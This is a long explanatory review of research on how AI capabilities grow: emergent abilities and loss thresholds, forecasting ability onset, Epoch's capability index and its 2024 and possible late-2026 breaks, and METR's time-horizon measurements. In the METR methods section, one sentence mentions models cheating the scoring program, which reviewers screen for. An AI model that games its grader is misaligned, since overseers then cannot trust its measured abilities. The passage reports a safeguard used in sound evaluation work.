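In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models on six tests mostly showed the same pattern.

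On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests of the same kinds), all three large models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

To see whether scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two multiple-choice exams with the probability that the model gave to the right option, which has no cutoff. The turning point remained. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they explain that this can happen without the model learning anything about the subject. Suppose a model always gives 70% to option A and 10% to each of the other three. If the right answers are spread evenly, its Brier score averages 1.02. If it switches to giving every option 25%, its score falls by about a quarter, to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, although it knows no more than before. Smooth improvement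 on a continuous metric therefore does not prove that an ability was growing all along.

Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise once the loss fell below 2.2, but the rise was gradual. The 2.2 figure depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it can't be used to infer the threshold for another developer's models. They tried continuous metrics only on the two exams. On GSM8K they scored final answers as right or wrong, and van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment with hints suggests that this kind of scoring misses real progress in small models.

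### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Even if an ability appears abruptly, researchers may be able to forecast it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started from models that were still at or near chance and fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on the task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, with higher pretraining loss. The more examples they used, the weaker the models that could show it. They described the scores with the formula

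score = B + A · max(E − L, 0),

where L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, B is the score before that point and A is how steeply the score rises afterwards. E itself depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k · (ln D)ᵅ + C.

The researchers fit the constants k, α and C to the data. They then extrapolated to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the point at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

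The forecasts used only the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, both partly and fully trained, and were checked against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. This margin is generous, because on the corrected Chinchilla fit, lowering the loss by 0.1 at around 10²² operations takes roughly eight times the compute. However, that fit describes other models, and many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

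When the team held back more of the data, it could still forecast the onset 4.3-fold ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9-fold on GSM8K, but only 2.3-fold on a grammar test and 1.9-fold on a test of common sense. The team also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored at most 0.16%. For that test, the team estimated that the onset would come at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

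Other experiments on small models can therefore predict some abilities that test scores alone give no sign of. The method requires knowing the task in advance and having examples to train on, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### Repeated training runs

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained hundreds that differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

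At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. As size increased, the share of networks that succeeded and their average score both rose mostly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. If the chance of success were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes, the average over many runs would rise evenly. But a researcher who trained one network per size would probably see a jump somewhere, and another researcher using different random seeds might see it at a different size.

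The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create it. The only abrupt change they found with size was the appearance of successful networks once the design reached three layers, though most networks of that size still failed. A skill may therefore require a real minimum model size, but a single series of models is a poor way to find it.

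Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team imitated repeated runs with Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version, reset the final attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, then trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. All copies of a larger version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that level with 10%.

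The copies near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so at least part of the jump on MMLU comes from learning that format rather than from suddenly learning law or history. This may also explain some of the bend that Du and colleagues found.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. The study used Pythia, a set of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covered five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely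 among models of the same size.

In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues traced in detail, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, these copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of the run. The main experiments tested each task with a single prompt, but the team reports that the findings also hold with several.

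### Sudden changes inside the model

A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens influence each prediction. Baherwani and colleagues also took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first saved copy of the model that could do a task and imposed them on the copy before it, which could not. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy had failed mainly because it lacked those patterns.

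The researchers saw the same process in an artificial task where each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply when the network learned which three input bits mattered for one of the outputs. When they steered attention to the right bits from the beginning, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

The best-known mechanism of this kind is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head uses what followed the earlier A B to help the model predict C. According to Barez and colleagues, these heads formed after roughly 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, the models suddenly became much better at using long passages of context. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability as the difference between the loss on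 the 500th token and the loss on the 50th. The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

The timing could have been a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues altered the network to make the mechanism easier to form. One-layer models, which otherwise never learn to use context in this way, then learned to, and deeper models learned it earlier. This is strong evidence that a new mechanism caused the sudden improvement.

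Small networks can also improve suddenly after a long delay, which researchers call grokking. The usual experiment trains a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network soon gets its training examples right but does no better than chance on new sums. After much more training, its accuracy on new sums rises sharply. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the method that such a network eventually uses, which relies on trigonometric identities, and found that it had been forming gradually while accuracy on new sums stayed flat. Accuracy jumped when the network came to rely on the finished method and lost its memorised answers.

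Grokking is evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can come from a gradual change in mechanism. The same may be true of induction heads. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads each improved gradually and only their combined effect looked sudden.

Neither phenomenon establishes what happens between generations of frontier models. Grokking experiments train a network repeatedly on a small dataset, and their other settings also differ from those of large-scale pretraining. Barez and colleagues note that no study has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to pretraining at that scale.

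Induction heads form in language models very early in training. If they formed after the same number of tokens, a model trained on 3 trillion tokens would have them within the first 0.2% of its run. An improvement that every model makes near the start of training can't explain why one generation can do something its predecessor could not. To find a mechanism that does, researchers would have to compare the insides of successive frontier models, whose weights companies mostly keep private. They would also have to know what to look for, and nearly all the studies so far identified the mechanism from a finished model. These experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for part of the difference between generations.

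### What remains of each position

The argument about metrics explains many of the jumps researchers reported in 2022, especially in arithmetic. A jump under all-or-nothing scoring is no longer good evidence that anything sudden happened inside a model. But the argument doesn't cover every case. Barez and colleagues conclude that sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during single training runs.

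A particular skill can appear suddenly in a particular training run, but there is little evidence that an ability appears at a fixed model size, because better data, fine-tuning and even a different random seed can all change the point at which it appears. None of these experiments found a sudden jump in all abilities at once. While four of Du and colleagues' tests showed no progress, scores on the other eight improved steadily.

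In practice, new abilities remain somewhat unpredictable. Forecasts of when an ability will first appear extend only to models trained with about two to four times as much compute as those the forecast is based on. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI forecasts that extended to a thousand times as much compute, but on tasks where small models already had some success.

The argument about metrics has little bearing on how useful a model is. Snell and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run at all.

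### Model size and calendar time

Experiments on model size measure how abilities change with compute or loss, not how fast they change from year to year. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and 175 billion for four- and five-digit addition, and the larger model used 13 times the training compute. But OpenAI presented both models in the same 2020 paper, so no time passed between them. For models at the frontier, the gap would depend on how fast developers increase compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 13-fold increase takes almost two years. If it grows sixteenfold a year, the same increase takes less than one.

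Sudden jumps also don't make progress accelerate. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute brought ten new abilities, each appearing suddenly. If compute grew at a steady percentage rate, new abilities would still arrive at a steady rate. Without faster growth in compute or faster improvement in methods, that rate would rise only if each tenfold increase brought more new abilities than the last. None of these experiments measured whether this happens in frontier models.

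How much warning a forecast gives also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 4.3-fold lead gives about a year of warning, and a 1.9-fold lead gives less than six months. If better methods raise the growth of effective compute to twelvefold a year, those warnings shrink to about seven months and three months.

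## Combined benchmark scores of successive models

Researchers need a scale that covers several generations of frontier models to find out whether they are improving faster than they used to, but no single benchmark (a standard test) covers that range. GPT-2 is far more capable than OpenAI's original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark separates models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle. When leading models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, which often happens within months or a few years.

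The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by using a formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, σ(α(C − D)), which predicts a model's score from its ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The paper uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three or fewer. A program searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced the scores. It used no release dates or training compute figures, so the method doesn't assume a trend over time.

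### How overlapping tests link models years apart

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B, released between them, took both.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | no result |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | no result | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the old test's difficulty is 0. For a score p, ability minus difficulty is then ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 1 for 73%, 2 for 88% and −1 for 27%. A's 50% on the old test therefore gives it an ability of 0, and B's 88% gives it an ability of 2. B's 27% on the new test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, which must be 3. C's 73% puts it one unit above, at 4. A and C never took the same test, but B took both, so we can compare their abilities, which are four units apart. We can also use the formula to estimate the scores missing from the table. A would score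 about 5% on the new test and C about 98% on the old one.

These units are arbitrary, because predicted scores stay the same if every ability and difficulty is raised by the same number, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are shrunk to match. Like Celsius, the scale needs two fixed points. The 2025 paper gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. If A were at 130 and C at 150 in the example, B would be at 140. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, uses other tests, so its scores are not interchangeable with ECI scores.

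A model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. If a fourth model is added to the example, with 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one, its results imply that the new test has a difficulty of 4, while B's imply 3. The best compromise is about 3.5, which raises C's ability from 4 to about 4.5. Epoch AI's scores shift similarly whenever it adds models or results. In its analysis of data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026 their scores were 153.1 and 153.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead.

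Models may saturate a series of benchmarks quickly because the benchmarks have steep slopes, rather than because progress is fast. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's result from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 points in combined score on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At a steady 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

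### What a single number leaves out

One number per model predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI therefore also offers separate scores by field. Its *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates each model's ability but keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index.

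The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. The 2025 paper tested this by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The estimated average pace of frontier progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 of the paper's units a year, around a central estimate of 0.55. This suggests that random gaps in the data have a limited effect, but the test would not reveal whether the whole collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which the paper considers likely.

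Developers may also train their models towards well-known tests. To check, the researchers estimated abilities once from benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. The reported benchmarks gave abilities 0.12 units higher, equal to between two and three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large. So there is no sign that training towards particular tests explains most of the rise. But the comparison covered only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it can't show whether developers trained towards tests more after the 2024 break than before. It would also not detect training that improves a whole type of task, such as competition mathematics, on both reported and unreported tests.

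### Three estimates of the 2024 break

Researchers have measured the break three times on this scale.

| Analysis | Frontier models covered | Fitted shape | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023 to November 2025 | One line with a bend | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | December 2021 to December 2025 | One line with a bend | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
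| Epoch AI, September 2026 | March 2023 to June 2026 | Two separate lines | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

The first two agree closely. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. At that rate, the paper's figures convert to roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year.

For the second analysis, Epoch AI kept the 17 models that set a record on release, tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The 90% intervals are wide. They run from 6 to 11 points a year before the bend, from 13 to 18 points a year after it, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI used two standard criteria that penalise the extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, by a factor of 5.7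 on the stricter one. It also scored better on the stricter criterion in about 80% of 2,000 random resamplings of the record-setting models. On the ECI alone, a bend is therefore likely but not certain. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve in this analysis.

People attribute the April 2024 break to reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, until that September. The September 2026 analysis suggests that the early date may come from fitting a single bent line, and not from anything that happened that April. Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting models of the older kind, without requiring them to meet. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a jump of nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. A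 single line with a bend can't jump, so it has to steepen before the jump occurs. Extended backwards, the two separate lines cross in February 2024, close to where the earlier analyses put the bend.

The figures for the old pace differ mainly because the analyses start at different points. The September 2026 analysis starts with GPT-4, which was far ahead of its rivals. The first model to beat it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came nearly a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. A trend line that starts at such a strong model is flatter. The earlier analysis also includes the climb to GPT-4. Its estimates rise from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, about 13 points a year, which is almost as fast as the rise with reasoning models. Taken at face value, the frontier rose fast, barely moved for a year and then rose fast again. The 8 points a year before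 the bend would then be an average over the first fast rise and the year of little change.

The early scores are too uncertain to establish that. GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116 and GPT-4's from 115 to 133. Even in the September 2026 data, GPT-4's interval is more than 9 points wide, which equals about a year and a half of progress at the old pace. The jump and the faster pace after September 2024 are better supported than any exact ratio of the new pace to the old.

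These data show no sign of further acceleration in progress among the reasoning models. The record rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or almost 15 points a year in both periods.

Many people were less impressed by GPT-5 than by GPT-4, but on the 2025 paper's scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger (about 1.0 units) than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (about 0.6). The later step may have felt small because OpenAI released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, the GPT-3 score depends on sparse data.

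### Eight curves and four measures

A bend is only one way to describe a speed-up. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from steady progress to growth that becomes infinite on a particular date. Here y is the measure of ability and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new pace or both |
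| Piecewise line | A straight line or one with a single bend | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | A pace that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
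| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at time t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, an exponential curve means that the horizon's growth rate itself grows exponentially. Epoch AI calculated the mathematics index by applying a formula like the ECI's to individual questions instead of whole tests.

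They prepared each dataset in four ways to check whether the pattern of releases had created the result. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score day by day, one holding it flat between records and the other drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

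A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with all later scores. Then they added the next observation, refitted the curve and repeated the process to the end of the data. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months following each fit.

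On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split forecast best. The shape of the data largely explains this. A single straight line rises too slowly to match the reasoning models. A smooth curve can match them only by steepening, and its forecasts then rise too fast, because the scores after September 2024 stay close to a straight line. Two separate lines allow for one jump followed by straight growth. They also had an advantage over the other curves because the researchers already knew that reasoning models had mattered and sorted the models accordingly, so the break did not have to be estimated from the scores.

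Some of the steeper curves did nearly as well. To see which were close to the best, Epoch AI repeatedly left out one observation, or a tenth of the days, and kept every curve that beat the best overall curve in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold on each of the three measures.

The curves are hard to tell apart over six months. If the pace is 14 points a year today and rises smoothly to 18 after one year and 22 after two, the ECI would be higher than under a constant pace of 14 by half a point after six months, 2 points after a year and 8 points after two years. The 90% interval for a single leading model is about 6 points wide, so we would need about two more years of data to distinguish gentle acceleration from a straight line. A hyperbolic curve close to the date at which it becomes infinite would be detectable sooner.

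WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line forecast its scores best, though it has few early scores. The three positive results are also not fully independent, because FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index.

Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in skills that are harder to grade. The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee good work in an ordinary job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

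### How soon a new speed-up could be detected

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses simulated data to test how long it would take to detect another doubling in the pace of progress. A typical simulation covers 600 models over ten years, with abilities that rise at a steady rate until 2027 and at twice that rate afterwards. Each model is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers then estimate the abilities from the scores alone, fit a line with one bend to the frontier models, and count an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set factor.

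When random variation was moderate and every model sped up, the doubling was detected within two to three months. The amount of random variation affected detection time the most, and increasing it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

This speed comes with frequent false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the procedure reported one 38% of the time on average, and 54% of the time in the worst conditions. If the pace really doubled in one period out of ten and the procedure caught nine out of ten such cases, only about one alarm in five would be real. The researchers therefore recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. They set it at a factor of 2 for the historical data, so the 2024 break, at 1.95, would have narrowly missed it.

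A real acceleration would probably be harder to detect than the simulated one. The simulated scores followed the same formula that the researchers used to analyse them. The simulated speed-up also began on a single day, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a real one might be more gradual. Between September 2024 and June 2026, reasoning models set a new ECI record only about every seven or eight weeks, so two or three months of evidence may consist of one or two models.

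### Was November 2026 a second break?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI gave it an ECI score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the score rose at a rate of more than 27 points a year, about twice the trend.

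A line through two models is a poor guide to the pace of progress, however. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5 Pro that October, the record rose at a rate of less than 2 points a year, even though progress had not stopped. A fairer test is to compare the new score with a forecast that Epoch AI made before the release. The forecast, published in September 2026, gives a range with a 90% chance of containing the next record score, depending on the model's release date. For 9 November, the range runs from about 164.4 to 173.9, with the trend at 167.9. GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 was inside the range for any date from September on. Claude Fable 5.2's score is at the top edge, and because Epoch AI reported it as a whole number, it could be just inside or just outside the range.

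The score is unusually high, at about 6 points above the trend, while none of the 13 models used to fit the line had been more than 1.7 points above it. But even if the trend has not changed, about one model in twenty should score above the range. If ten record-setting models each had that chance independently, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would score above it. The score may also change as Epoch AI adds results, particularly on the hardest benchmarks. Few models have done well on those, so their difficulty is uncertain, and the 2025 paper suggests that the method tends to overestimate it.

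GPT-4 is a useful precedent for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about five months ahead of its own trend. GPT-4 scored 3.2 points above the ECI trend line for models of its kind, equal to six months of progress at the pace of the time. The frontier then barely moved for almost a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions GPT-4's record run at the top of the index. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4's score helped determine the line it is measured against and Claude Fable 5.2's did not.

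Later in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. A strong result from a second developer makes it less likely that the jump was a fluke at one company. But it doesn't help to distinguish a one-off jump from a faster pace, because both models came out within days of each other.

Later releases could help distinguish between three explanations for Claude Fable 5.2's score. If the model was early and the old trend continues, the record should be around 175 in May 2027. If there was a one-off jump followed by the usual 14 points a year, it should be around 181. If the pace doubled in June 2026 and stays there, it should be around 188. Adjacent forecasts are 6 or 7 points apart, about the width of the uncertainty in one leading model's score, so it will probably take several releases to choose between them. As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 is weak evidence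 of a second break in the trend and a reason to watch for one.

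## The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's time horizon is easier for a newcomer to interpret than the ECI because it uses a familiar unit, the hours a skilled person would need to complete a task. The most widely quoted figure for the pace of AI progress is the horizon's doubling time, which is how long the frontier horizon takes to double. Published doubling times have fallen from about seven months to less than four. Most of that fall appears to be a real speed-up, but some comes from METR's choice of tasks.

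### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 take a person less than a minute, 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and 7 are research problems designed to take eight hours. A program scores each attempt. These are some of the tasks:

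| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, if possible 30-fold, by writing code for graphics chips |

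To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals to do it with the same instructions as the AI. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

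METR then connects the model to software tools and has it attempt each task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program. Next, METR fits the S-curve p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)) to the model's success on tasks of each length t, which gives its 50% horizon h and the steepness β. Finally, it plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms,

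log₂ h = a + d/T,

where d is the release date and T is the doubling time.

OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates a single model's curve. METR's original figures, which the forum user tdo (2025) lists in *tdko's Shortform*, were 137 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. These two figures determine the whole curve. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so β · ln(137/25) must equal ln 4, which gives β = 1.386/1.701, or about 0.81.

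| Task length | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, so GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, but it fails one in nine ten-minute tasks. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

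The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so neither is an independent check on the other. A model that improves only on very long tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because the fitted curve becomes flatter (METR, 2026).

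### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the length of tasks that models could complete had doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. They suspected that it had grown faster since 2024, but had few models on which to base this.

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the old and new sets of tasks.

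| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both figures in the first row use the old results for them.

Most of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 89 comes from leaving out the earlier models. The table shows that, on the old tasks, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by 44%, while changing the tasks and keeping the same window cuts it by about a fifth. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate throughout, leaving out the earlier models would not have shortened the doubling time. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, though. For models since 2023, the interval on the new tasks runs from 107 to 161 days, and the 2024 figure is based on even fewer models.

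The new tasks made progress look faster, even for the same models. The estimate for the first GPT-4 (March 2023) fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) rose from 289 minutes to 320. On the old tasks, the horizon doubled 5.7 times in the 32 months between the two models, or once every 5.6 months. On the new tasks, it doubled 6.5 times, or once every 5.0 months. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

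METR changed the tasks again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on a set that includes much longer and more open-ended work. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

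A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. The fast pace therefore continued through 2026, with no sign that it increased, even though seven months, four months and 3.6 months suggest continuing acceleration when quoted one after another. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours by METR's corrected estimate. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 40 hours a little over six months later, which is roughly what happened.

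The conversion from human time to difficulty may also have exaggerated the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may reflect the scale rather than faster progress.

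This can't explain the speed since then, because Fithian found that difficulty rose almost steadily outside that stretch. On the January tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two models, both with wide intervals, but it is close to the November 2026 figure.

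### When the tasks run out

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or almost ten months of progress at the recent pace. On the same day, METR noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete, and explains that intervals become very wide when few tasks remain that a model can't do. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

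With GPT-5's value of β, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 64% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon would complete 76%. If METR tested them on 31 such tasks, random variation in the choice of tasks would give each result a standard error of about 8 points. METR could easily miss a doubling of the horizon or measure one that hadn't occurred.

Adding longer tasks reduces saturation, but timing people on them is expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November set are estimates too. The new horizons are therefore less limited by saturation but depend more on estimates of how long people would take.

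Kinniment and colleagues also use METR's own capability index (MCI). An index like the ECI can help with this problem, because it doesn't require anyone to know how long a test would take a person. But it can't separate two models that both solve nearly every task.

### Work that needs judgment

Almost all the tasks behind the trend have answers that a program can check. The November update added some that don't, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. METR also studied the automation of AI research from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

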